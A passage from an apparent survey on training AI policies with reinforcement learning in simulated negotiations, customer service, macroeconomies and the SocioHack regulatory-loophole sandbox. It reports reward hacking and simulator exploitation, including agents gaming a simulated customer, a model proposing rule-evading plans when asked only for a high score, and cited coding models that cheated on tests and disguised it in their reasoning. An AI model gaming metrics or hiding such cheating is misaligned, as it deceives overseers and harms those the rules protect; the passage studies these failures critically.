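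Bergemann and colleagues first ran 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models of the time. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest seller, opening at three times its cost and then conceding quickly. It kept 77.0% of the surplus and still closed 95.6% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share (24.3%), yet it closed the fewest deals (86.4%). A model can therefore hold out for a good price and still reach agreement, at least with other language models.

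The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each first imitated negotiations that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 using GRPO. These are the results against GPT-4.1 in bargains where a deal was possible:

| | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B seller: deals closed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
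| 14B seller: share of surplus | 39.4% | 51–68%, depending on the item's price level | 40.2% |
| 8B buyer: share of surplus | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

Imitation taught the models to be selective, because the demonstrations showed when to hold out and when to walk away. The 14B seller became too selective, and the portion of all available surplus that it earned (the share multiplied by the deal rate) fell from 38% to at most 34%. The 8B buyer had been so weak that imitation also raised its deal rate, from 53.5% to 69.8%, and its portion of the surplus rose from 12% to 28%.

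RL reversed most of this. Its reward had four parts:

R = 0.5 · valid messages + 0.5 · working commands + 0.5 · consistency + share of surplus

The last part is 0 if there is no deal, and also 0 if the agent accepts a deal at a loss. For the helmet seller, whose cost is 60, it works out as follows:

| Result | Share of surplus in the reward |
| --- | --- |
| Sells at 75 | 0.375 |
| Sells at 61 | 0.025 |
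| Walks away | 0 |
| Sells at 55, a loss of 5 | 0 |

A poor deal scores higher than no deal, and a deal at a loss scores no lower than walking away. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that this pushed the models towards closing deals. The 8B seller's mistakes fit that explanation. When no price could benefit both sides, it sold to o3-mini at a loss 4.0% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after RL.

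But the payoff rule can't fully explain this. Walking away really is worth nothing to the seller, and a policy that often gets good terms still earns more reward than one that settles for poor ones. Closing more deals helped the 14B seller, whose portion of all available surplus recovered to 40%. The 8B buyer, however, lost half its share with no reported rise in its deal rate, so its payoff fell. The other parts of the reward, worth up to 1.5 of the maximum 2.5, may be responsible. The consistency part penalises accepting a worse deal than one the agent has already refused, and an agent that settles early has fewer chances to do that.

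Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with a reward that makes bad deals costly. For a budget B, a seller's cost C and a price P, the reward for a deal is

(B − P) / |B − C|

In the helmet example, the distributor's reward would be 25/40 = 0.625. Walking away earns 0, paying more than the budget earns a negative reward, and even proposing such a price ends the episode with a reward of −1. The simulator also intercepts any reply in which the seller model would sell below cost, so the buyer can't learn to profit from that mistake.

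The 30-billion-parameter buyer began by offering close to its full budget. It soon learned to open very low, which led to deadlocks between the 12th and 20th training iterations. It then learned to support low offers with persuasion, and eventually captured more surplus than models over ten times its size, including against stronger sellers that were not used in its training.

### Agents that learn their simulated customer

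An unrealistic counterpart remains a problem even when the payoff is exact. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in customer service, where a program scores the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. The agent can't earn a reward just by sounding convincing, but it still depends on what the simulated customer tells it.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, both times with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's *temperature*, which controls how random its wording is, to 0.1 in one run, making its replies predictable, and to 1.0 in the other. They then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

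| Customer in training | Training reward | Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Test with GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.1 | Higher, rises faster | Stays high | Retail score peaks around steps 600–700, then falls sharply |
| Temperature 1.0 | Lower | Stable | Stable or improving, and eventually the better of the two |

Zeng and colleagues call this *user-simulator hacking*, a form of simulator exploitation in which the agent learns phrasings that draw hints or favourable replies from one model. The paper presents these results as curves without exact final scores, but the curves show that a developer who watched only the training reward, or tested with the same simulated customer, would have chosen the worse agent.

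The same caution applies to LOGIGEN's main result, a rise from 40.7% to 79.5% on τ²-Bench, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The paper compares the 79.5% with the 80.0% that GPT-5 scored with GPT-4.1 as the customer. However, the main training run used the more varied setting of 1.0, which had held up in the experiment.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) found a similar weakness in bargaining over contracts with seven to ten terms. They trained seller models against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. On a scale from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract, the standard training added 0.078 points for a 31-billion-parameter model and almost nothing for one with 2.3 billion.

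Raising the small model's learning rate tenfold added 0.050 points. But that seller did 0.175 points better against the GPT buyer than against Claude, while the gap for the other small sellers was 0.032 to 0.079. Fragments of code had also started appearing in 91.6% of its messages. The experiment used only one new buyer from each company, so it can't show whether the seller had adapted to GPT models in general or just suited this one. The firm would learn more from a second, unrelated test buyer than from another thousand negotiations with the first.

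### More than two players

A distributor negotiating with one firm may also be negotiating with that firm's rival. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) found that a policy trained on isolated negotiations reached far fewer agreements once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. A policy of the same design trained alongside rivals avoided this drop, but it failed in use because some of its inputs had different values than in training.

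Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToMPO*, train a policy to consider several other players. In their main game, players choose partners and then decide how much effort x to invest. Player i receives

αᵢxᵢ − xᵢ²/2 + δ Σ Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − c Σ Gᵢⱼ

where α is the player's productivity, G is 1 for a partnership and 0 otherwise, δ is the benefit of working together and c is the cost of each partnership. Take α = 1, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3. A player who invests 1 earns 0.5 alone and 0.7 with a partner who also invests 1, but only 0.4 with one who invests 0.4. Choosing a partner therefore means predicting what that partner will do.

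The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learns to imitate o3's investment decisions, then learns to choose partners through RL. ToMPO inserts each choice of partners into a recorded round in which o3 played everyone else, and the reward depends partly on how closely the resulting network resembles o3's own. Zhang and colleagues report a 35% improvement over GRPO in following the rules and cooperating. Some of that improvement comes from giving valid answers more often rather than from better strategy, since the untrained model often broke the rules. Because the other players' moves are recorded, those players can't respond in later rounds to a partner who let them down.

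Predicting opponents may not be the main difficulty. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used language models' internal activity to decode what the models had inferred about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. Acting optimally on those inferences would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Adding the inferences to the prompt didn't reliably help, which is a reason to train models to make the decision itself.

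### Tests with people

EPO's adviser and the negotiators in Bergemann and colleagues' study faced only other language models. Bergemann and colleagues list the lack of human counterparts as a limitation, and evidence from customer service suggests it matters. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. The simulated users made the tasks easier, which inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction. The benchmark's exact rewards were unrelated to how people rated the service.

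In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) worked with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated distributors could be further from reality than simulated customers, because a real distributor has reasons to bluff and delay, while a customer wants the task to succeed.

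In one classroom study in *PieArena* (2026), students playing sellers bargained with a language-model buyer, and 92.1% of the 89 completed sessions ended in a deal. The study compared a basic agent with a more elaborate one, so it doesn't show whether practice against simulated counterparts improves results with people. The best evidence that it does is still Cicero, whose Diplomacy training also drew on a large archive of human games.

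Records of price bargaining also exist. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations. They also cite earlier agents by Green and Plunkett, which learned from eBay's records and outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer. Developers could use such records to make a simulated buyer respond to an offer for a used camera as people do. The records would help the bicycle firm less, because a distribution contract also covers exclusivity, credit and delivery, and companies rarely publish how they negotiated one.

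## Economic policy trained in macroeconomic simulators

When a central bank raises its interest rate, households and firms across the country respond. Economists have built simulated economies for decades to estimate such effects, and researchers now use some of them to train policies with RL.

The standard type is the *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model. A bare version has one equation each for households, firms and the central bank:

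- y = yᵉ − s(i − pᵉ − 2) + demand shock
- p = pᵉ + κy + cost shock
- i = 1 + 1.5p + 0.5y

In these equations, p is inflation, i is the interest rate, and y is the *output gap*, the percentage by which production exceeds what the economy can sustain. The superscript ᵉ marks the value people expect next quarter, and s and κ are constants that set how strongly households and firms respond. Households spend less when the interest rate is high compared with expected inflation. Firms raise prices faster when they expect inflation or when demand is strong. The third equation is the Taylor rule, a well-known 1993 description of US interest rates. With inflation at 2% and no output gap, it gives a rate of 4%.

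In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, a jump in energy prices raises inflation, and the central bank responds by raising its interest rate. Households then postpone purchases, production falls, and weaker demand brings inflation back down. "Dynamic" refers to the role of time and expectations, "stochastic" to random shocks such as the jump in energy prices, and "general equilibrium" to the requirement that everyone's decisions fit together, so that households buy what firms sell. Larger models add banks, housing, taxes and foreign trade.

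### One history, two simulated economies

The Taylor rule is already a policy in the RL sense, with inflation and the output gap as the state and the interest rate as the action. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, used RL to look for better rules. They didn't train in a DSGE model. They fitted two simpler simulators to the same US data from 1987 to 2007, one made of linear equations and the other of small neural networks. Training minimised a loss that counts deviations from 2% inflation and from a zero output gap equally:

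L = 0.5(p − 2)² + 0.5y²

They then replayed the 20 years in each simulator, keeping each quarter's estimated shocks but changing the rule. The table compares four simple rules. Its second column shows the result of each formula in an awkward case, with inflation at 3% and production 2% below potential.

| Rule | Interest rate in the awkward case | Loss, linear economy | Loss, neural-network economy |
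| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual US rates | – | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 4.5% | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced approach (reacts twice as strongly to output) | 3.5% | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Trained in the linear economy | 7.9% | 1.80 | – |
| Trained in the neural-network economy | 3.4% | – | 1.18 |

Each trained rule beat the standard rules in its own simulator, but in the same situation one sets an interest rate more than twice as high as the other. The simulators also rank the Taylor rule and the balanced approach in opposite orders, so at least one simulator must be wrong about the real economy. This allows simulator exploitation, in which a trained rule can score well because of errors in its simulator. The most useful test would be to run each rule in the other's simulator, but the comparison doesn't include it.

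The neural networks fitted the data better, with a 25% lower squared error. However, in these networks, higher interest rates *raise* inflation when production is below potential. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this comes from the 1990s, when falling computer prices helped lower inflation while the economy recovered. The Taylor rule's 4.5% therefore makes inflation worse in this simulator, which helps explain the rule's very poor score. The most flexible rule trained in this simulator, itself a neural network, cut the loss by 45.5% compared with actual US rates, though some of that gain may depend on the simulator's unusual response to interest rates.

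### The Lucas critique

A simulator that fits past data perfectly can still mispredict the effects of a new government policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when public policy changes, so relationships fitted to past data may stop holding.

Suppose firms set prices according to p = pᵉ + 0.5y. For years the central bank has kept inflation near 2%, and everyone expects 2%. A simulator fitted to those years learns p = 2 + 0.5y, which makes it look as if one extra point of inflation always buys two points of output. Let the government's score be the output gap minus the square of any inflation above 2%. If it allows x points of extra inflation, the simulator gives

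2x − x²

The score is highest at x = 1, where inflation is 3%, the output gap is 2 and the score is 1. But the relation between inflation and output held in the data only because nobody had tried to use it, and once firms and households expect 3% inflation, the output gap returns to zero and the score falls to −1.

A structural simulator, such as a DSGE model, represents expectations separately in its equations. If people fully anticipate the extra inflation x, the score is −x² and the best choice is x = 0, so a policy trained in that simulator adds no inflation. The modeler still has to choose how people form expectations. If people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, the government gains output for a few years but is worse off afterwards, and a policy that heavily discounts later years might still choose extra inflation.

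Training across several simulators helps if they differ in the assumption that matters, which here is how expectations respond to inflation. If expectations never change in a share w of the simulators, and people fully anticipate the new inflation in the rest, the average score for x points of extra inflation is 2wx − x², which is highest at x = w. With an even split, the policy chooses half a point of extra inflation. If people do anticipate it, the score is −0.25 instead of −1, so the mistake is smaller but remains. If nine of ten simulators share the wrong assumption, the policy chooses 0.9 points and scores −0.81.

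Training a policy among people who fully anticipate it is also technically awkward. Flak (2025) explains in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* that the current state of such an economy depends on what people expect the central bank to do. The simulator therefore needs the whole policy rule to compute even the present quarter, but the rule isn't complete until training ends. Flak leaves this kind of foresight out. His trained policy reduced expected losses by 10% to 50% compared with standard Taylor rules, but only in a simulated economy that remains open to Lucas's objection.

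### Eleven held-out economies

Hinterlang and Tänzer accept that the critique applies to their two fitted economies. They expect the effect to be small, because the central bank was aiming for low and stable inflation throughout the period. That argument is weak for the rule trained in the linear economy, because in the awkward case it sets a rate 3.4 points above the Taylor rule's, a difference households would surely notice.

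Their better answer was to test the trained rules in 11 macroeconomic models not used in training. These range from three-equation models to one that the International Monetary Fund uses for six economies. In each model, they replaced the central bank's equation with the rule being tested and solved the model again, so that people with forward-looking expectations knew the new rule and planned accordingly. They then measured how much inflation and output varied under each rule, relative to the Taylor rule.

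In the held-out models, the trained rules generally gave more stability than the standard ones. This is evidence of transfer, since nothing in the training rewarded good results in those models. But in both fitted economies, the trained linear rule that used only current inflation and output had beaten the one that also used the previous quarter's values. Rules with the earlier values did better in the held-out models, so a developer who chose the best rule from training would have chosen the wrong kind.

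The neural network rules had the best training scores, but testing them in other models would have required nonlinear versions of those models. So Hinterlang and Tänzer could test only the linear rules there, and they had to drop the limit that stops interest rates from falling below zero. The 45.5% improvement was therefore measured only in the simulator in which the rule was trained.

The eleven models are also not fully independent. At least two extend a third, the Smets–Wouters model of 2007, and could share its mistakes. Another has purely backward-looking dynamics, so its households don't respond to a new rule until they feel the effects. Agreement among the models shows that a rule's performance doesn't depend on the details of any one of them, but they could all be wrong about how people react.

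Whether language models can learn economic policy in macroeconomic simulators is still an open question. Researchers have designed an experiment that trains one with RL inside six DSGE simulators. Each turn, the model reads the state of the economy and a summary of how public discussion of it has shifted, then chooses a measure and its size. The reward depends on what happens in the simulated economy, not on how persuasively the model explains its choice. The design compares GRPO with proximal policy optimisation, whose value network might help because interest-rate changes take several quarters to work. It also includes held-out simulators and shocks based on the pandemic and on real decisions by the European Central Bank. There are no results yet, so neither the expected difference between the algorithms nor transfer has been tested.

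Such an experiment would also have to deal with Lucas's objection, even though its simulators are structural. Simulated households can use a linear rule's formula to predict the central bank's decisions. A language model has no such formula, so the easiest way to connect it to the simulator is to treat each of its decisions as a surprise. The households would then keep expecting the old rule, however often the model departed from it.

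### Economic World Model: one simulator to choose and to score

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator without training its language model, a version of DeepSeek Flash. The model proposes tax or pension measures, receives the simulated effects of each, and then chooses among them.

The simulator combines economic equations with neural networks that model households. Mi and colleagues trained the networks on US surveys from 2014 to 2018 to predict how households change their spending and working hours. They then held the networks fixed and tried 512 settings for the rest of the economy to find the one that best matched 2015 to 2019. The table shows how much higher GDP and hours worked were in the simulated year 2025 when the language model could try out its ideas first than when it decided directly.

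| Measures | Scenario | GDP | Hours worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax | No shock | +8.89% | +13.29% |
| Tax | Epidemic in 2020 | +10.29% | +15.28% |
| Pension | No shock | +2.05% | +3.10% |
| Pension | Epidemic in 2020 | +2.69% | +4.07% |

The simulator used to choose the policies also produced these scores, and the paper describes no check with a second simulator. A model that can test policies in the simulator that scores them has an advantage over one that can't, even if the simulator is partly wrong. The result shows that a language model can use a simulator to pursue a stated goal. When the goal was welfare instead of GDP, the model chose higher and more progressive taxes, which in the simulation raised welfare by 34.4% and lowered GDP by 11.1%. These results don't establish whether any of the policies would have the same effect in the United States.

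The GDP gains came mostly from lower taxes that led people to work more, so the answer depends largely on working hours, a weak part of the simulator. Its predictions of how individuals' hours changed had a normalised error of 0.94 on later survey data, where always guessing the average change would score 1. Individual errors can cancel out across a population, but only if the simulator gets the average response to taxes right, and the survey comparison doesn't test that separately. The household networks also stay fixed when taxes change, so simulated households can react to a lower tax bill but can't adopt new habits, such as saving more because they expect the tax cut to be reversed.

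Accurate forecasts also don't show that the simulator responds realistically to a tax, which is what the language model has to learn from it. The simulator's one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and capital, but it missed the downturn of 2020. When Mi and colleagues imposed an 8% cut in working hours for that year, output fell and then grew by 5.2% in 2021, close to the actual 6.1%, although consumption recovered much too slowly. This test uses a real event, but it checks the response to a pandemic rather than to a tax.

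Mi and colleagues simulated a temporary surge in government borrowing in both their own simulator and a 1999 model by the economist Mark Gertler. In the short run, consumption rose and investment fell in both, but output rose by 0.1% in theirs and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's. A language model told to maximise GDP would therefore choose the borrowing in one simulator and reject it in the other. Nobody knows which simulator is right, but a measure that raises GDP in both would be a safer choice.

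*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) uses separate simulators for choosing policies and for evaluating those choices. In its system, MechSim, language models study several candidate simulators, then rank six to nine measures against an epidemic or a supply problem. A more detailed "oracle" simulator then determines which measures were best. For COVID-19, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, 82% of MechSim's top three choices were among those the oracle preferred, compared with 71% for the best alternative method.

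However, the oracle's preferred set seems to be large. The reported scores imply that it holds about five measures, so picking at random would be right 56% to 83% of the time, depending on the number of candidates. On measles, MechSim's top three choices scored 61%, against 72% for another method's. These modest results are more informative than a 10% gain in GDP measured in the simulator itself, because the system could have failed. The oracle is still a simulator, and economic policy would need one that differs from the candidates in how people respond.

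### Citizens who learn too

Another response to Lucas's critique is to let the simulated people learn alongside the government. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes the best-known example, the AI Economist of 2022. Its citizens gather materials, trade and build houses, and each learns through RL to maximise the benefit of its after-tax income minus the effort of earning it. At the same time, a planner learns to set the tax rates. To keep training stable, the developers first trained the citizens under random taxes, so that they had some experience of every rate before the planner began setting them.

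In a one-step economy where economists can calculate the best tax from a formula, the planner found nearly the same answer. In a more complex simulation with four citizens, it beat a version of that formula by 8% on one measure of welfare. Highly skilled citizens also learned to shift income between tax periods to pay less. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and a simulator with households whose behaviour was fixed could not have produced it. But citizens can take only the actions the simulator includes, so they can't emigrate, work off the books or vote to replace the planner.

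A simulator can be unrealistic even if its citizens learn. Rawat also reports on a 2025 system in which 1,000 simulated households adapt to the government's taxes. Its developers calibrated the simulator to US data, and the learned tax policy raised simulated GDP per person nineteen-fold compared with the actual 2022 federal income tax. No income-tax reform could do that in the real United States. Comparing simulated gains with the measured effects of past tax reforms would take little effort and would catch errors of this size, but it would not catch an error of 9%.

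## SocioHack: plans that follow rules and defeat their purpose

Citizens in the AI Economist learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income between periods, without breaking any rule of the simulation. SocioHack, a research sandbox from June 2026, tests whether a language model trained with RL will find similar loopholes in many kinds of regulation. It contains every stage of a synthetic pipeline, in which a language model acts as the simulator and a points system provides the score. The training prompt gives the policy the goal of a high score, with no mention of loopholes.

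### Seventy-two sets of rules

Each environment describes a role, the rules that apply to it and the results that earn or lose points. There are three groups:

- The 32 *historical* environments use real regulations, such as those on securities trading, bankruptcy and credit cards, as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. The policy doesn't see the later amendments, which serve as an answer key.
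- GPT-5.1 wrote the 20 *synthetic* environments, following a human-written example, and built each around one or two of ten types of loophole. In one type, people manipulate whatever the authorities count. In others, they stay just below a threshold, or take a gain now and leave the cost for later.
- The 20 *fictional* environments keep the mechanisms and point values of the synthetic ones but move them to places such as a magical academy, where knowledge of real institutions is little help.

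The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes its plans in ordinary prose. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then simulates each plan by identifying which of the environment's listed actions the plan triggers and estimating the new state from a written description of each action's effects. A separate prompt then adds up the points.

The developers fixed these descriptions, called the *dynamics*, before training, so two plans that trigger the same actions should have the same consequences, however well each is written. Without them, Gemini would have had to invent each plan's effects on society, and a persuasive plan might have earned points for benefits that nothing in the environment supports. Fixed dynamics also let a person check separately whether Gemini read the plan correctly and whether it added up the points correctly. However, the dynamics are written in prose rather than code, so Gemini still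 has to interpret them.

### The reward for four plans

The human-written example is about schools that try to raise their graduation rates. Suppose a school has 100 final-year students, 70 of whom are on course to graduate. It earns one point for each percentage point of its reported graduation rate and loses 100 points if it falsifies records.

The reward for a plan is its eligibility, which is 0, 0.5 or 1, plus its rank by points within the group of plans written for the same prompt. SocioHack uses groups of six, but four are enough to show how this works. If the rank runs from 0 for the fewest points to 1 for the most, the rewards might be:

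| Plan | Points | Eligibility | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tutor struggling students, so that 76 graduate | 76 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | +0.21 |
| 2. Steer 20 weak students to other schools before the count | 87.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | +0.88 |
| 3. Tutor more students by partly ignoring a spending limit, so that 80 graduate | 80 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 | +0.04 |
| 4. Record every student as a graduate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |

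Under the second plan, the reported graduation rate is 87.5% (70 of 80 students), although no additional student has graduated. Its advantage is about four times that of honest tutoring. Each advantage is the reward minus the group's average of 1.125, because SocioHack uses Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

Ranking also lets one method work across very different points systems. The best plan in a government procurement environment scored 72,000 points and the best in a credit card environment scored 328, but each would rank first in its group.

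### Closing one loophole before the next round

When a plan exploits a loophole, Gemini writes a new rule to close it. The system adds this *patch* to the prompt for the next round, so the policy has to find a different loophole. Each environment gets ten rounds of six plans.

A good patch for the school would count students who leave during the year as non-graduates. The second plan would then score 70, less than honest tutoring. A poor patch would forbid schools to "push out" weak students, and the policy could then propose the same transfers as "individual guidance on alternative pathways". SocioHack's developers found that many of Gemini's patches were poor in this way, because they restricted a plan's visible wording without removing what made it work.

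The developers extended training to 100 rounds in five historical environments, and the policy kept finding new loopholes, between 12 and 65 in each. But the highest scores mostly came early, in two environments by the second round. In four of the five environments, none of the final round's plans passed. The patches therefore made the rules harder to exploit, but the developers are concerned that many of the later, low-scoring plans still used the same underlying mechanism in more compliant language.

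### What the policy found

Gemini measured success by comparing the plans with the answer key. A plan matched a later amendment if it exploited the weakness that the amendment addressed. *Recall* is the share of amendments matched by at least one plan, and *precision* is the share of plans that matched an amendment. In the historical environments, RL reached 61.25% recall at 90.85% precision. The table compares its recall with that of three methods that search for high-scoring plans without changing the model, each with the same budget of 60 plans per environment.

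| Method (recall in %) | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting over several rounds | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolution (combining and altering good plans) | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| RL | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Training added only 7.5 points to what the untrained model achieved with independent attempts on the real regulations, and it did worse on the fictional ones. Most of the ability to find these loopholes was therefore present before any RL. This fits with *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), which studied models whose goals conflicted with ambiguous instructions, without training them on regulations.

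The historical environments also can't distinguish discovery from memory. The amendments are public, and so is much of the commentary on the abuses that led to them. In an environment about drug patents, SocioHack's earliest patches matched a 2003 US reform and a 2013 Supreme Court decision, in that order, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed. Gemini wrote the patches and had probably read about this legal history, so it may have been recalling it rather than rediscovering it.

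A transfer test gives better evidence that RL taught something general. Policies trained only on the historical environments did better on the other two groups than policies trained on those groups directly, by more than 15 points for the best checkpoint. The policies couldn't have remembered the loopholes in the fictional institutions. However, the 15-point margin comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so a developer who had to choose one in advance should expect a smaller margin.

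Broad plans can also raise recall. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets combined so many tactics that it matched nine of the ten amendments in its environment. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) used a stricter test, in which lawyers planted a serious flaw in existing legislation and only one answer was correct. The best of six models found the flaw 10% of the time. Those models are now old, so the gap between 10% and 61% reflects both progress in models and the difference between the tests.

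### Why safeguards had little effect

The model often refused when the prompt bluntly asked it to hack the system and find a loophole. It almost never refused when the prompt asked for a high score instead, although it proposed similar plans. When asked to review its own plans, the policy flagged only 37% of the loopholes that RL had found. It did best on plans with obvious legal or ethical issues and poorly on procedural ambiguities.

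The developers also multiplied the penalties in the points system by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed total recall. The school example suggests why, because the transfer plan never triggers a penalty and so keeps the highest reward whatever the penalty's size. Multiplying the penalty by 20 lowers the falsification plan from 0 points to −1,900, but that plan was already last, so no reward changes. Removing the penalty gives the falsification plan the most points, but it is still ineligible and earns a reward of 1, while the transfer plan earns 1.67.

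Other safeguards changed the training itself. In three environments, making the policy's output less random reduced average recall from 70% to 57%, the largest drop of any setting. It also made the policy explore less, so the policy would probably find fewer good honest plans too. With ten amendments in each environment, the drop is only four amendments out of 30, and results for individual environments varied a lot between settings.

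A penalty for diverging from the original model left recall between 67% and 73%. A similar penalty worked for Diplodocus because it kept the agent close to human play, which contained the conventions the agent needed. SocioHack's original model already writes plans that exploit most of the known loopholes, so staying close to it can't prevent such plans.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming. Instructions not to cheat on tests delayed and reduced cheating during RL but did not prevent it, and the models often hid or disguised what they were doing in their written reasoning. One model could still identify the tricks as cheating, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

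### Did the policy only fool the simulator?

SocioHack's plans might have scored well because Gemini misread them. To check, eight people reviewed 64 plans, with two people judging each. They saw the plan, the list of possible actions and the actions Gemini had recorded, and decided whether Gemini's reading was reasonable. They accepted it in 115 of 128 judgements (89.8%).

Gemini recorded no action for 18 of the 64 plans because they described legitimate behaviour that matched nothing on the list, and the reviewers accepted all 18 readings. For the other 46 plans, which matter most, both reviewers accepted Gemini's reading in only 34 cases, or 74%. The reviewers didn't see the resulting state or the points, so their check did not cover whether the dynamics were realistic.

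Those 18 plans also suggest that the simulator may leave few ways to score without exploiting the rules. A plan that triggers no action has little chance to change the state and earn points, so if an environment's action list mostly contains exploits, the policy has little to gain from an honest plan, however good. This can happen even though the prompt contains no request for loopholes.

The developers also tested whether the policy model could predict the simulator's scores. They showed it 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, each pair in both orders, and asked which plan would score higher. In each pair, only one plan had earned positive points. The model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to pick the first plan.

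The developers take this as evidence that the policy was not just exploiting Gemini's preferences. But a policy can exploit a simulator without being able to predict it. RL makes high-scoring behaviour more likely whether or not the model can say why it scored well, and Singh's walking policies exploited a simulator they could not describe. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes that a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour. The test also counts against the conclusion that the policy understands the rules it exploits, because a model that did should have been able to tell a successful plan from an unsuccessful one.

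The match with real amendments is stronger evidence. Gemini's misreadings would not be expected to coincide with weaknesses that regulators later closed, yet about nine in ten of the policy's plans matched one. Two human annotators also judged 100 pairs of plans and amendments. Their final verdicts agreed with Gemini's on 93, although they had initially agreed with each other on only 83. Simulator errors therefore probably explain some of the rewards but not most of the loopholes. Scoring the same plans with a different model would show how many they explain, much as a second customer model exposed the weakness in LOGIGEN's agents.

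### A correct simulator with an incomplete objective

A wrong simulator and an incomplete objective can both make a bad plan score higher than a good one, but they need different remedies. Suppose the school's simulator predicts that tutoring will produce 95 graduates when it would produce only 76. The school will be disappointed when it carries out the plan, and better data on tutoring would correct the error.

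The transfer plan works as the simulator predicted. 20 students leave for other schools, 70 graduate, and the reported rate rises to 87.5%. The points system rewards that rate and doesn't count the students who left, so a more accurate simulator would recommend the same plan, and trying it in the real world would confirm the score. To change the result, the authority has to reward something closer to what it wants, such as the number of the original 100 students who graduate from any school.

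It could still miss other things that matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every possible situation. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model in which a person values several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. They derive conditions under which continued optimisation makes the person's true utility arbitrarily low.

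For instance, suppose the school divides 100 hours between exam preparation x and everything else y, and the true value is ln x + ln y. An even split is worth 7.8. If the objective counts only exam preparation, a split of 99 hours to 1 scores higher but is worth 4.6, and a split of 99.9 to 0.1 scores higher still but is worth 2.3. As y approaches zero, the true value falls without limit while the measured objective keeps improving.

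Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, among other remedies, letting the person update the objective over time. SocioHack updates only the rules. Its patches restrict what the policy may do, but the points system still rewards the same results, so the policy always has an incentive to find another way around the rules. The bicycle firm would have the same problem if it trained a policy to maximise profit and banned each objectionable method the policy found.

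### From the sandbox to real institutions

*can we rely on law*, an essay that discusses SocioHack, points out that real legal systems supplement the wording of their rules with broad standards that courts apply afterwards. Many countries, for example, have general anti-avoidance rules, which let a court cancel the tax savings from an artificial arrangement. A plan that follows every written rule in SocioHack might therefore fail before a judge. But SocioHack patches a successful loophole before the next round, while a legislature can take years, so real loopholes may remain profitable for much longer than simulated ones.

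Language models can also find flaws in current law. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used them to identify German regulations with provisions that may be void because the government failed to cite the necessary legal basis. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had recorded these flaws before, so the models were not recalling known cases. But Ringe and Folkerts note that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation. The researchers searched for flaws deliberately, so their work doesn't show that a model trained on an ordinary business objective would find and use them.

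SocioHack bases its starting situations on real regulations and its final test on the amendments that followed, but the rewards during training depend on written dynamics and Gemini's interpretation of them. No person or agency carried out any of the plans, so the results can't show how often such a plan would survive a court case, how much harm it would cause, or how much profit would remain after legal costs.

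The developers suggest that regulators could use the same method to look for loopholes in draft rules before they take effect. Draft rules have no later amendments to check the results against, so lawyers would have to judge each proposed loophole themselves.

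## International crises: simulated players compared with human experts

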